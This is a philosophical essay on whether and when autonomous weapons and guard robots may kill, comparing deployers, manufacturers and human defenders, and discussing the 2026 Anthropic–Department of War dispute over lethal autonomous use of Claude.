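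The robot is more like a dog that roams the yard while its owner sleeps than one that someone sets on a burglar. If the roaming dog kills a burglar, whether the owner has killed him seems to depend on the dog's training. An owner who trained the dog to attack strangers and left it loose has killed the burglar by means of the dog. If the dog was a gentle pet that attacked unexpectedly, the owner has not killed the burglar, though the death may still be partly the owner's fault. The guard robot is more like the trained dog, and is arguably an even clearer case, because a dog attacks from fear or excitement while the robot applies a description that the parent chose. A robot that rewrote the description for itself would be more like the pet.

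### Burri on whether a machine's decision is flawed

In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, Burri (2018) argues that a targeting decision is not always morally flawed simply because a machine made it. She considers the objections about rules, reasons and responsibility, and a fourth, that machines are heartless. Arandjelović (2023) describes her argument in detail in *A Case for "Killer Robots"*, though he is a computer scientist who favours the weapons more strongly than she does.

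Burri accepts that applying a moral principle to a particular case always requires interpretation. But she thinks a conscientious commander can do most of the interpreting beforehand, by deploying the machine only where it can identify conditions sufficient to make killing permissible. For example, a commander might use it in a stretch of sea where only enemy warships sail. The parent might arm the robot only on nights when no visitors are expected and the older children are at home.

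In this way, the deployer could make the moral decision even though the machine selects the target. The view does not extend to a commander who sends the same machine into a crowded town, because that leaves most of the interpretation to the machine. Arandjelović considers this restriction unnecessary, arguing that interpretation must be mechanical even in humans because the brain obeys the laws of physics. But that does not show that a particular weapon can tell a murderer from an uncle with a toy, so Burri's commander is right to be cautious.

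Burri answers the objection about reasons by saying that only something capable of reasoning can show disrespect by killing without the right reason. She also rejects the comparison between a machine and a sociopathic soldier who happens to receive only permissible orders, because only those orders keep the soldier from doing wrong, whereas the machine in the argument is supposed to be morally perfect. This is a good reply about a perfect machine, but a real weapon would carry out a wicked instruction as readily as the soldier would. Someone who thinks the deployer does the killing has a better answer to the objection, which is that the parent installed the robot for the right reason, to protect the child.

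Burri partly accepts the objection about heartlessness. She thinks that when a soldier fighting for a just cause would run very little risk, it is morally best for him to do the killing with empathy, feeling the weight of the decision. But she still thinks it reasonable to use a machine to remove even that small risk. She also supports developing the weapons because armies should not expose their soldiers to unnecessary danger, and because machines could protect them from the mental harm of fighting.

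If the deployer does the killing, using a robot may not spare them mental harm. The parent would wake up to discover that they had killed a man. They did not have to see it, but a conscientious parent might find the knowledge hard to bear.

### Which justifications pass to the deployer

The intruder's liability is the easiest justification for a deployer to use. It is agent-neutral, so a neighbour would be as justified as the parent in using a robot to defend the child. But the deployer chooses the robot's equipment, and this may affect whether killing is necessary. A parent who bought a robot with a rifle when one with a Taser would have done as well resembles the defender who deliberately left the Taser at home.

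An agent-relative permission less clearly covers killing by robot. Suppose a villain has drugged the intruder, and only the child's family may kill him. If the parent who deploys the robot counts as the killer, the parent's bond with the child seems to be enough, since it lasts while the parent sleeps. Strangely, the parent might then be able to use a robot where a human bodyguard would have to refuse. The robot needs no justification of its own, but the bodyguard is a moral agent with no special bond to the child, and would need a separate justification for killing an innocent man.

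But the parent may not be the only killer. If the people who built the robot also kill the drugged man, they kill an innocent person for a child they have never met. The manufacturer could say that it only supplied a weapon, as a gunsmith does. That argument would be less convincing if its engineers were still updating the software that picks out the victim.

A lesser-evil justification can also cover killing through a machine. Suppose a railway engineer programs a switch to divert any runaway trolley from five people onto one workman. The engineer kills the workman through the switch, with the same justification as someone pulling a lever. But the engineer must decide in advance how many lives saved would justify killing one person, whereas someone at the lever could see that the one was a child, or that two of the five were already climbing clear.

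Parry's justification from orders would cover an officer whose superiors order her to activate a weapon, provided the order is not clearly mistaken. It would not extend to the weapon, because the weapon has no judgement to set aside in favour of an authority's.

Excuses depend on the killer's state of mind when acting, and the parent acted months before the shooting. If the robot shoots the teenager who came for his ball while the parent is asleep, the parent cannot plead terror at the moment of firing, which is the excuse frightened defenders are most likely to need. A parent who switched the robot on in panic at the sound of breaking glass, or because someone was holding a gun to the parent's head, would still have an excuse. A reasonable mistake about how well the robot recognises children might also be an excuse.

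### When the machine does something nobody foresaw

Leveringhaus worries that a military robot might learn, after one child throws a rock at it, that children in general are threats. If it then shoots a child, it seems wrong to say that the officer killed the child in the way that the parent kills the intruder. A reader who commented on Robillard's essay made the related objection that when people program a weapon first to learn and then to fire on the basis of what it has learned, any one person's connection to the death becomes very weak. Even if someone is responsible in principle, it may be impossible in practice to work out who.

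Robillard answers that either somebody should have foreseen the harm or it was an accident, no different from an unforeseeable malfunction in any other weapon. He concedes that learning might make a machine's decisions truly its own, but insists that the machine would then be a full agent. The example of the dog shows that a machine could make its own decisions without being a full agent. Burri points out that a programmer who hides a weapon's unpredictability is reckless. Arandjelović rightly replies that a danger the programmer knew about was foreseeable.

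These replies are mostly about blame. Distinguishing an unexpected method from an unexpected victim is more helpful for deciding whose killing it was. If the robot shoots a murderer through the banisters from an angle nobody had thought of, it has still done what the parent installed it to do, and the parent has defended the child. If it shoots the postman, the parent has helped to cause his death without defending anyone, and the justification for killing intruders does not apply. The view therefore works for killings that fit the deployer's instructions. The same is true of a pistol. A parent who fires at an intruder and hits the postman has no justification for that death either, though perhaps an excuse.

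### Intending to stop attackers

It may also seem odd to say that the parent decided to kill this particular man. The parent wanted attackers stopped, had never heard of him, and perhaps hoped that nobody would ever break in.

Leveringhaus distinguishes the programmer's "macro-choice" to kill members of some category, such as enemy soldiers, from the machine's "micro-choice" of one member over another. He compares this to firing a mortar at enemy positions. Even if nobody ever knows why one soldier died and the man beside him lived, the operator killed that soldier. A general intention is therefore enough to make someone the killer. The intruder is an even clearer case, because the intruder came to fit the parent's description by threatening the child, while the soldier may have died only because of where he happened to be.

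The objection would also wrongly imply that some defenders who shoot an attacker dead have not killed him. A parent with a pistol may intend only to stop an intruder and not want him to die, as Aquinas thought a defender should. If the intruder dies, the parent has still killed him, though the parent's intention may affect whether the killing was permissible.

### When many people contribute

Many people contribute to what the robot does. An engineer trained its camera software for a salary, a company sold the robot for a profit, and an installer mounted it in the hallway. None of them was trying to save this child. Robillard admits that what a weapon does may not match the intentions of anyone who contributed to it. He attributes this to the limited knowledge of people in any large group, not to the machine's autonomy. He suggests dividing responsibility among the contributors using ideas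 from the law of civil wrongs, such as the strict liability of companies that distribute drugs. These ideas might help a court decide who should pay, but they do not show that any of the contributors was justified in killing.

The best reply is that it is enough for the person who uses the weapon to have the justifying reason, and not every contributor needs it. The gunsmith who made the other parent's pistol was also working for money, but the parent's shot is no less justified for that. Skerker and colleagues likewise think that what matters in war is soldiers' relationship with those who decide to use a weapon, not with those who design it. Otherwise, they argue, soldiers could attack an elderly engineer because he had helped design an enemy aircraft thirty years earlier. The view is therefore more plausible if it assigns the killing to the deployer and not equally to everyone who built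 the machine.

The deployer is easy to identify in the house but may be much harder to identify in an army. A ministry might choose the categories of target and a general the region, while a junior officer activates the weapon knowing only that her superiors want it running by dawn. She would then be the one who acts, while her superiors have the reasons. She might be able to rely on the authority of her orders. If she can't, she has no justification for activating the weapon, however good her superiors' reasons are.

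### A permission to kill someone the deployer never sees

Even if the parent is the killer, the timing is a problem. A parent who shoots an intruder with a pistol has permission to kill him and acts on it at the same moment. But when the parent installed the robot, nobody was threatening the child, so nobody was liable and the parent was not permitted to kill anyone. By the time the intruder became liable, the parent was asleep and knew nothing about him.

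Perhaps the parent gains the permission when the intruder raises his gun, and the robot acts on it while the parent sleeps. Or perhaps the parent always had a conditional permission to kill anyone who later threatened the child when nothing milder would work. Either way, the parent relies on a description written months earlier. A parent standing in the hallway might recognise the man as a confused neighbour, or notice that he was lowering the gun. Courts have faced a similar problem with trap guns, which also fire when their owners are away. It remains unclear whether a permission to defend the child covers killing a man the parent never sees, in circumstances the parent could only guess at.

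## The view that machines should be used if they kill fewer innocent people

The comparison so far has assumed that the parent and the guard robot shoot the same man. In practice, frightened people and faulty machines sometimes shoot someone else, perhaps at different rates. Many defenders of autonomous weapons think how often this happens matters more than who does the killing or what goes on in the killer's mind. They say the army should send a machine instead of a soldier if the machine would kill fewer innocent people.

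The argument for this view starts with people who are not liable to be killed, such as the teenager who climbed in to fetch a ball. Anyone who exposes him to a risk of death needs a justification. Protecting the child may justify some risk, but only as much as that protection requires. If the robot would protect the child just as well and is less likely to shoot the teenager, a parent who stands guard with a pistol instead exposes him to extra risk without making the child any safer, and must justify that choice on some other ground. The same applies to an army that sends soldiers when machines would kill fewer bystanders.

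This argument shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the matter. Someone who accepts the dignity objection, or who thinks a person must be answerable for every killing, believes there is a good enough reason to send the soldiers. They would have to give that reason to the families of the extra people the soldiers kill.

No one is obliged to minimise the risk to others regardless of the expense or sacrifice. A motorist, for example, may drive at thirty miles an hour even though ten would be safer. But armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can be cheap and keep soldiers out of danger, so an army could seldom claim that expense or danger to its soldiers justified choosing a method that kills more innocent people.

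A greater difficulty is that each innocent person has a separate claim not to be killed. Suppose using a machine instead of soldiers would halve the number of innocent deaths in a valley but double the number of shepherds killed, because the machine sometimes mistakes a shepherd's crook for a rifle. The shepherds have a complaint that their neighbours' greater safety does not answer. The army could reply that fewer deaths overall is the lesser evil, but on most views a small reduction in deaths would not be enough to justify using the machine on that ground.

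### Sparing the soldiers

Some arguments for machines are about protecting soldiers rather than bystanders. In 2010 the American philosopher Bradley Strawser defended remotely controlled drones with a principle of unnecessary risk, which forbids a state to expose its soldiers to lethal risks it could avoid. He argued that if a drone can replace a crewed aircraft in a just war without a significant loss of capability, the state must use the drone. Strawser does not extend this to autonomous weapons, because he thinks the principled objections to them override it. He later developed two such objections with Purves and Jenkins.

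Erich Riesen, another American philosopher, thinks Strawser's principle should cover psychological and moral risks to soldiers as well as the risk of death. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, he points out that a drone pilot in Nevada is safe from enemy fire but may still suffer from depression or guilt, or be to blame for a wrongful death. He concludes that a state fighting a just war has strong reason to use autonomous weapons once they comply with the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled weapon does, even if they do no better.

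Riesen supports the point about blame with an example. An army is considering a drone strike on a house that contains three important terrorists and three civilians. It can leave the decision to one commander, or to a secret vote by four ethicists, three civilians and four commanders. Even if the commander and the panel would make the same mistake, Riesen prefers the panel, because each member would bear less of the blame. He compares blame to pain, which is worse when one person suffers all of it than when a hundred people suffer a little each.

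The comparison is doubtful. If eleven people vote for a wrongful killing, each may be more than an eleventh as guilty as a lone commander would be. Riesen also admits that sharing responsibility might make drone pilots careless, but says it could not affect how an autonomous weapon behaves. Sharing responsibility could still affect the engineers who test the weapon and the officers who decide where to use it.

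Sparing soldiers cannot justify killing more civilians, because soldiers have taken on some of the risks of war and most civilians have not. Without Riesen's condition that the machine must be at least as good as the humans it replaces, an army could use machines to protect its pilots' peace of mind even if more civilians died as a result.

### How reliable a weapon must be

No weapon is perfectly reliable. According to Riesen, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller addressed this problem in 2016 with an idea from engineering ethics, the tolerance level, which specifies how reliable a technology ought to be. A regulator can set how strong a bridge must be, for example, even though nobody can promise that it will never fall. Similarly, an international body might set the maximum acceptable share of civilians among those killed by autonomous weapons in a given type of attack.

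A tolerance level would also help to answer Sparrow's question about who should stand trial. The manufacturer is to blame if its weapon falls short of the standard, the officer if they use it in conditions it was not built for, and the members of the international body if they set the standard too low. But some innocent people will die even if the standard is right and everybody meets it, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths, so Riesen is too quick to conclude that there is no responsibility gap. Most people accept similar deaths from well-tested medicines.

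It is also unclear how strict the standard should be. If soldiers kill thirty civilians in a campaign, a machine that killed twenty-nine would meet Riesen's condition, although a better machine might kill five, and calling off the campaign might save them all. If people have a claim to the lowest risk available, that suggests the standard should become stricter as machines improve. Averages can also mislead, because a thousand copies of the same software might all make the same mistake at once, while a thousand soldiers make different mistakes at different times. A sensible standard would limit the harm done on the worst day as well as the average harm.

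Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, suspects that people who work on ethics and policy tend to overestimate the threat from new technologies and underestimate how much existing rules, such as product liability, can cover. But he expects those with power to resist any rule that restricts them, and sees a significant risk that regulation will be ineffective. This is a serious concern when the rules apply to an army.

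### A killer with no life to protect

The theory of self-defence seems to give a robot less justification for killing than a person has. A person under attack may kill to save their own life, but a robot has no life to save. Thomson would not allow anyone to kill to save a wallet, and a robot is morally more like a wallet than a person. If someone attacks a robot and endangers nothing else, the robot may not kill the attacker to preserve itself.

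For bystanders, however, it is an advantage that a machine has no life to protect. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2010 that machines might eventually fight more justly than soldiers, partly because they can act conservatively. Suppose that one in twenty cars that ignore a soldier's signal to stop at a checkpoint carries a bomb, and the other nineteen carry people who are lost or confused. If the soldier waits to find out which kind of car is approaching, he may die, so many people would at least excuse him for firing. A robot alone at the checkpoint could wait until the car reached it, because the army would at worst lose the robot.

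The condition of necessity explains the difference. Waiting is milder than shooting but could get the soldier killed. The robot would lose nothing that matters morally in itself by waiting, so a shot that might be necessary for the soldier would be unnecessary for the robot.

Riesen adds that armies should use non-lethal weapons whenever they can do so without putting their soldiers at unnecessary risk. Soldiers can seldom use them safely, because an enemy who survives may shoot back, but an army could expose a machine to that risk. He cites John Canning, who in 2009 hoped for a "dream machine" that would destroy people's weapons and leave the people alive. If a civilian kept a gun for protection, such a machine would destroy only the gun, whereas a nervous soldier might shoot the civilian.

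The advantage is smaller when someone else is in danger. The guard robot can't wait to see whether the intruder will shoot, because the child could be shot in the meantime. But if the robot can move, it might drive into the line of fire and take the bullet, so shooting the intruder might not be necessary. Few people would require a stranger to save the intruder's life this way.

More importantly, the advantage doesn't depend on autonomy. A pilot steering a robot from Nevada is also in no danger at the checkpoint and can wait for the car. Riesen accepts that the argument about non-lethal weapons applies equally to remotely controlled machines. The argument is therefore a good one for removing soldiers from the checkpoint, but not for removing the human from the decision. To justify removing the human, defenders of autonomous weapons have to show that a remote pilot would be slower or less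 accurate, lose the radio link, or suffer from having made the decision.

A machine also holds its fire only if whoever deploys it has programmed it to. An army that has paid millions for a robot may prefer it to shoot first. Enemies might learn that the robots wait before firing, and send more car bombs.

### Fewer deaths per strike, but more strikes

Even if machines make fewer mistakes, they may kill more innocent people, because armies may use them more. Suppose that in a year of war an air force with human pilots carries out 1,000 strikes and kills 30 civilians, while machines would kill only 10 in the same number of strikes. But machines are cheap and need no pilots, so with them the air force carries out 5,000 strikes and kills 50 civilians.

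| Who selects the targets | Strikes | Civilians killed per 1,000 strikes | Civilians killed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Machines | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Machines | 5,000 | 10 | 50 |
| People | 5,000 | 30 | 150 |

The example shows that a safer weapon does not necessarily make a war safer. If 100,000 civilians live in the area, each one's average risk of death rises from 3 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 when the machines arrive. People who argue that civilians have a claim to the lowest available risk can hardly ignore this increase, since by their own premise the civilians have a complaint against whoever bought the machines.

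But if a strike will go ahead anyway, the civilians nearby face a third of the risk with the machine, so the example does not show that a human should carry out any particular strike. It also does not show that the extra 4,000 strikes are wrong. If they destroyed artillery that would have killed 200 people in a besieged city, they would have saved more lives than they took. If the air force instead began to attack targets that had never been worth a pilot's time, many of the strikes would probably be disproportionate.

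An air force that bought the machines and still carried out only 1,000 strikes would kill just 10 civilians, so a defender of the weapons can rightly say that the fault lies in how the air force uses them. But a government deciding whether to buy them has to consider what its air force will actually do. Unless something reliable limits the number of strikes, the total number of civilians killed matters more than the number killed per strike.

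### Easier wars, armed groups and massacres

The same reasoning applies to whole wars. If fewer soldiers die or come home traumatised, voters lose one of their main reasons to oppose war, so governments may start more wars. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini raised this objection in 2017. Riesen replies that it counts equally against remotely controlled drones and anything else that makes fighting safer. He thinks that the extent to which safer wars lead to more wars is an empirical question, and that the objection lacks support until someone shows that autonomous weapons differ from earlier technologies in this respect.

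The first reply works only against people who accept drones. The second is better, since nobody wants to ban body armour for fear that it encourages war. But drones, unlike autonomous weapons, need crews, so the number of trained crews limits how many drones an army can fly at once. Safer wars could also do good if they made governments more willing to stop a genocide abroad. It is hard to say whether such wars would outnumber the unjust ones.

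Armed groups might also obtain the weapons. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list autonomous weapons alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks as risks of deliberate misuse. In their view, AI removes bottlenecks in all three, so one determined person might do what used to take a team of experts and a great deal of money. Killing on a large scale has usually also been limited by the need for people willing to do it. A militia that wants to murder everyone in a town needs gunmen who will do it, and a ruler who wants to fire on protesters needs soldiers who will obey.

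Defenders can answer that people have carried out massacres without such machines, so human reluctance to kill is a weak safeguard, and that a militia willing to murder a town would not obey a treaty. Both points are fair, but a weak safeguard is still worth keeping, and a militia would have less to buy, steal or copy if armies did not mass-produce small, cheap weapons that hunt people. A warship's anti-missile gun adds little to this danger. The objection therefore supports strict limits on some autonomous weapons but not a ban on all of them.

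Better engineering would not remove this danger and might increase it. A machine that could reliably identify members of one ethnic group would help a ruler who wanted to kill them.

### Opposition that depends on reliability

Some people oppose autonomous weapons for now because they don't think the weapons work well enough. In 2026 this position became the subject of a public dispute between the US military and Anthropic, an American company whose language model, Claude, the military had been using. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses".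 Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

In a memorandum on 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, and to use models free of restrictions that might limit lawful military applications (Department of War 2026). He also wrote, without estimating either risk, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not quite do what people intend.

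After Anthropic refused, Hegseth accused it on social media of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. His argument was about who should decide, and he did not claim in the post or the memorandum that Claude was reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belonged to the military. The department's negotiator, Emil Michael, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for permission to make an exception.

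The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. In August the District Court ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a similar designation under a different law. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

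Anthropic's reasons for refusing matter to the moral question. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that, without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops, and that they needed guardrails "which don't exist today". He had also offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, which would be hard to explain if he believed that no machine may ever take a life.

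In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic again objected to the weapons because current models were unreliable, but it objected to mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. More capable AI would make the surveillance worse, since it could build a fuller picture of each person's life. A commenter in an online discussion of Amodei's statement found the contrast odd, describing the objection to surveillance as a moral line and the objection to the weapons as "not wrong but early".

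Amodei has another worry about autonomous weapons, which would remain even if the weapons were reliable. According to the District Court, he discussed them together with surveillance in an essay published in January and called for firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". This is close to the worry about a ruler who no longer needs obedient soldiers. But a constitutional safeguard against such rulers might address it, and he does not claim that being killed by a machine is wrong in itself.

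The objection in Amodei's February statement would no longer apply if tests showed that the weapons were reliable and the army had the guardrails he asks for, but an objection in principle would still apply. Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) filed a brief in support of Anthropic, but anyone who accepts what Pope Leo wrote two months later would have to keep opposing the weapons after Anthropic had stopped.

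Amodei's view is closer to Riesen's than to the Pope's, because he and Riesen would both accept autonomous weapons that performed well enough. Riesen asks only that they match the average human-controlled weapon, while Amodei does not say how reliable they would have to be. But Amodei mentions the judgement of "highly trained, professional troops", which suggests a higher standard than that of a frightened conscript.

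## Whether the killer's reasons change what is permitted

Riesen and Amodei judge an autonomous weapon by how well it performs. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that even a machine that never shot the wrong person would kill in a defective way, because it does not act for the right reasons. How much this defect matters depends on an older dispute about whether a killing can be permissible whatever the killer's reasons. If it can, a machine's lack of reasons does not by itself make its killing wrong, but if only someone with the right reasons may kill, a machine that lacks reasons may not, however accurate it is.

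Philosophers can examine this question without discussing machines, because people also kill for bad reasons. Three versions of the intruder case differ in why the killer shoots. In the first, the parent shoots the intruder to save the child. In the second, a neighbour sees him aim at the child but shoots him out of long-standing hatred, caring nothing for the child. In the third, a passer-by who just wants to kill someone sees him through the window and shoots him without knowing that he is attacking anyone. In all three, the intruder is liable to be killed, nothing milder would have stopped him, and the child survives.

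Almost everyone would think less well of the neighbour than of the parent, and the passer-by has a murderer's intentions. It is less clear whether the neighbour or the passer-by did something morally forbidden.

### Why motives might not matter

Thomson found it absurd to tell a pilot that his intentions determine whether he may bomb a factory beside a hospital. In a 1999 article on assisted suicide, she applied the same reasoning to a doctor whose dying patient is in great pain that only a lethal dose will relieve. She argued that if the doctor may give the injection at all, he may give it whether he wants to end the pain or the patient's life. Otherwise, a patient whose only doctor hated him would have to go on suffering.

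The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed this view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He separates whether someone may do something from how well they decided to do it. A neighbour deciding whether to fire has to consider the gun, the child and the alternatives. His feelings about the intruder do not count for or against firing. He can also choose whether to shoot, but he cannot choose at that moment to love the child, so a rule that let him shoot only out of love would be of little use to him.

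Scanlon thinks that a person's reasons can still matter. They help to predict what the person will do next. A neighbour who shoots out of hatred may go on shooting after the intruder has dropped the gun, so a policeman should watch him closely, though the first shot was still permissible. Reasons also affect what Scanlon calls the meaning of an act, which is the significance that the person's reasons for doing it give it for other people. The intruder's family might be horrified to learn that the neighbour enjoyed killing him. Scanlon thinks this is usually a ground for blaming the neighbour, not for saying that he should not have fired.

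Scanlon accepts that the reason can make the act wrong in a few kinds of case. An employer, for example, may turn down an applicant for many reasons, but not because of his race. Someone who raises the dignity objection could argue that killing someone without recognising him as a person is like discrimination, where the attitude is part of the wrong. But the applicant was entitled to fair consideration for the job, and the intruder had no similar right to go on threatening the child until someone had considered him properly.

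### McMahan's reply

McMahan's 2009 article *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* defends the importance of intentions by pointing out how much of ordinary thinking about war depends on them. If intentions make no difference to permissibility, it is hard to explain why terror bombing should be forbidden but bombing a factory allowed, when both bring the same military benefit and kill as many civilians. Thomson is willing to give up that distinction, but many people are not.

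Those who think intentions affect what is permitted also have an answer to Scanlon's point that people cannot choose their reasons at will. People can notice that they are about to kill someone for a bad reason, and refrain. So it is not absurd to tell a pilot that he may not bomb the town if his purpose is to terrorise it.

This is good advice for the pilot, because refraining spares people who have done nothing to lose their rights. It is terrible advice for the neighbour, because refraining lets a child die so that a murderer is not shot by someone who hates him. Intentions therefore seem to matter most when the victim is not liable to be killed. McMahan's account of liability fits this conclusion, because it makes the intruder's liability depend on what he has done, not on what his killer feels. Someone can accept McMahan's reply about terror bombing and still think that the neighbour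 may shoot.

The robot's lack of reasons is therefore a weaker objection to its shooting a murderer than to its turning a trolley onto a workman.

### The constable and the wood thief

The passer-by raises a different problem, because he does not know the facts that would justify the shot. English judges considered a similar case in *R v Dadson* (1850), which Beale's *A Selection of Cases and Other Authorities upon Criminal Law* (1894) reprints. George Dadson was a constable guarding a copse from which people had been stealing wood. He saw William Waters come out carrying stolen wood and called to him to stop. Waters ran, and Dadson, who had no other way of catching him, shot him in the leg.

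The law then allowed an officer to shoot a fleeing felon if there was no other way to arrest him, but not someone who had committed a lesser offence. Stealing wood was ordinarily a lesser offence, but the defence said it was a felony in Waters's case because he had several previous convictions for it. Dadson did not know about these convictions. The trial judge told the jury that neither a felony Dadson did not know about nor his belief that it was his duty to fire could justify the shooting. The jury convicted him of shooting with intent to cause grievous bodily harm, and the higher court upheld the conviction without hearing argument from any lawyer.

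Dadson might have been found guilty even if he had known about the convictions. Beale also reprints an Irish case from 1839, in which a gamekeeper named Murphy shot a man who was carrying off fallen branches. The judge agreed that the man was committing a felony and that Murphy could have arrested him. But he did not accept that Murphy could shoot him, because this would punish, perhaps with death, a crime for which the law had set milder penalties. Dadson's shot may also have been disproportionate, so his case is an imperfect comparison for the passer-by's.

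A defender can also act for the right reason but be wrong about the facts. In 1638, a servant in William Levett's London household secretly brought in a woman named Frances Freeman to help with the housework, and later hid her in the buttery. Levett was woken by a report of thieves and came down with a rapier. His wife saw a stranger in the dark and cried out, and he thrust into the buttery and killed Freeman. The judges held that this was not manslaughter, because he had acted in ignorance and meant her no harm. Levett, whose victim threatened nobody, went free, while Dadson, who shot a man the law might have let him shoot, was convicted of a felony. Both results seem reasonable if a court is judging the person, but odd if it is judging what happened.

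### Robinson and Fletcher

In 1975 two American legal scholars, Paul Robinson and George Fletcher, debated whether courts were right to make justification depend on what a person knows. In *Competing Theories of Justification* (Robinson 1996), Robinson again defends a "deeds" theory, under which the facts are enough to justify an act. *Testing Competing Theories* explains that this theory justifies conduct that avoids a greater harm and that people would be glad to see repeated in the same circumstances. A "reasons" theory instead justifies people who act for the right reason, even if they are mistaken. Robinson thinks the deeds theory also makes it easier to tell the public what the law permits, because it separates permitted conduct from forgivable mistakes.

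Fletcher replied in *The Right Deed for the Wrong Reason* that the killer must act because of the facts that justify the killing. The law forbids killing and makes an exception for people who have good reason to break the rule. The passer-by had no such reason and was merely lucky that the facts could justify the killing, so Fletcher would not let him benefit from the exception.

The British legal philosopher John Gardner, who sets out the two positions in *Justifications and Reasons*, thought that an act is justified only if there are sufficient reasons for it and the person acts on those reasons. His view explains why Dadson lacked a justification, and it means that Levett had only an excuse. But those who hold that a justified person must act for the right reasons disagree about what the right reasons are, as Edwards (2023) notes in *Justification and Motivation*. It is unclear, for example,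 whether the neighbour must want to save the child or need only know that shooting will save it.

| Who shoots | Knows the child is in danger | Reason for shooting | If the facts suffice | If the killer must act on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Yes | To save the child | Justified | Justified |
| Neighbour | Yes | Hatred | Justified | Not justified, if hatred was the only reason |
| Passer-by | No | Wants to kill someone | The killing is justified, but he is guilty of attempted murder | Guilty of murder |

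Both sides would convict the passer-by. Westen (2018), in *Unwitting Justification*, argues that they disagree about whether the crime was completed or only attempted. He takes from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff the case of Jill, who shoots Earl dead in a restaurant because she dislikes his nose. Unknown to her, Earl was about to murder a business rival, and nothing else would have stopped him. Jill did everything she thought was necessary to murder an innocent man, so she is guilty of at least attempted murder.

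Westen sides with Robinson, drawing on Plato's *Laws*. Plato held that a would-be murderer who fails deserves as much punishment as one who succeeds, but that the city should punish him less because it is relieved that nobody died. Westen argues that people would feel similar relief that Jill shot Earl, since he would otherwise have killed his rival. This is a sensible way to decide her sentence, but it does not show that she was permitted to shoot, because people would be just as relieved if lightning had struck Earl.

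In another of Westen's cases, a mother diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track to kill her enemy, and learns afterwards that it would otherwise have killed her child. Westen thinks that if a parent who knew about the child could permissibly have turned the trolley, the mother is guilty only of attempted murder. This is harder to accept than his view of Jill, because the enemy had done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, and the mother overrode that right without knowing of anything that could justify it.

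Westen doubts that anyone can document a real case of this kind apart from Dadson's. Such cases may be rare when people do the killing, since people usually know roughly whom they are shooting and why. Machines may make them more common, because a system that learns from examples can pick out someone it is permissible to kill by a feature that doesn't justify killing them.

### Two guard robots

Suppose one guard robot fires when its software detects a gun pointed at a child. A second robot's manufacturer carelessly trained it on pictures in which most of the burglars wore dark coats, so it fires at strangers in dark coats. An intruder in a dark coat now points a gun at a child. Either robot would shoot him at the same moment and save the child.

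If the facts alone can justify a killing, both shots are justified. If the killer must also act on those facts, the dark-coat robot's shot is not justified, because the robot would have fired whether or not the man was threatening anyone. The gun-detecting robot is harder to classify. It fires because of the fact that makes the shooting permissible, which Dadson did not do, but it does not believe the child is in danger or treat the danger as a reason. Fletcher was writing about people, who usually take a fact as a reason when they respond to it, so his argument does not settle whether a justification requires taking the fact as a reason or only responding to it.

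Whether the robot responds to the right fact seems to matter more than what it believes about that fact. A parent choosing between the robots would have good reason to avoid the one that looks for dark coats, since it may later shoot an uncle wearing one. Provided the other robot already fired in all the right cases and no others, it is much harder to say what the parent would gain if it also had a belief about the gun. This suggests that a robot can meet much of the requirement without having a mind, though it does not refute Fletcher's view of human defendants, whose guilt depends on what was in their minds.

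### Bad reasons and no reasons

A machine without reasons might seem worse than the neighbour because it does not see the intruder as a person, whereas the neighbour's hatred is at least directed at somebody. The neighbour also knows he is ending a life, might be ashamed of it later, and could be talked out of it.

In most other respects, bad reasons are worse than none. The neighbour's hatred makes him likely to shoot too soon, or to shoot again when the danger has passed, and it expresses contempt for the man he kills, while the robot expresses nothing. People who lose a relative in a landslide grieve, but they do not also have to live with knowing that someone wanted the death. If the neighbour's hatred does not make his shot impermissible, it would be strange for the mere absence of a reason to make the robot's shot impermissible.

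If a machine has no intentions, a different problem arises in lesser-evil cases. On one account, it is wrong to push the heavy man off the footbridge because whoever pushes him intends to use him to stop the trolley. A robot without intentions could then push him without committing this wrong. So an act forbidden to everyone on the bridge might become permissible if they had a machine do it, which can't be right.

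The obvious solution is to look at the deployer's intentions. Whoever sent the robot to the bridge with instructions to stop trolleys by pushing people off the bridge intended to use someone as a means of stopping a trolley, and did wrong. If a weapon destroys a factory and kills civilians next door, the officers who deployed it can claim that the deaths were a side effect only if they had set it to attack the factory. If it malfunctioned, fired at the civilians and set the factory alight by chance, the officers can't cite destroying the factory as their reason for killing anyone.

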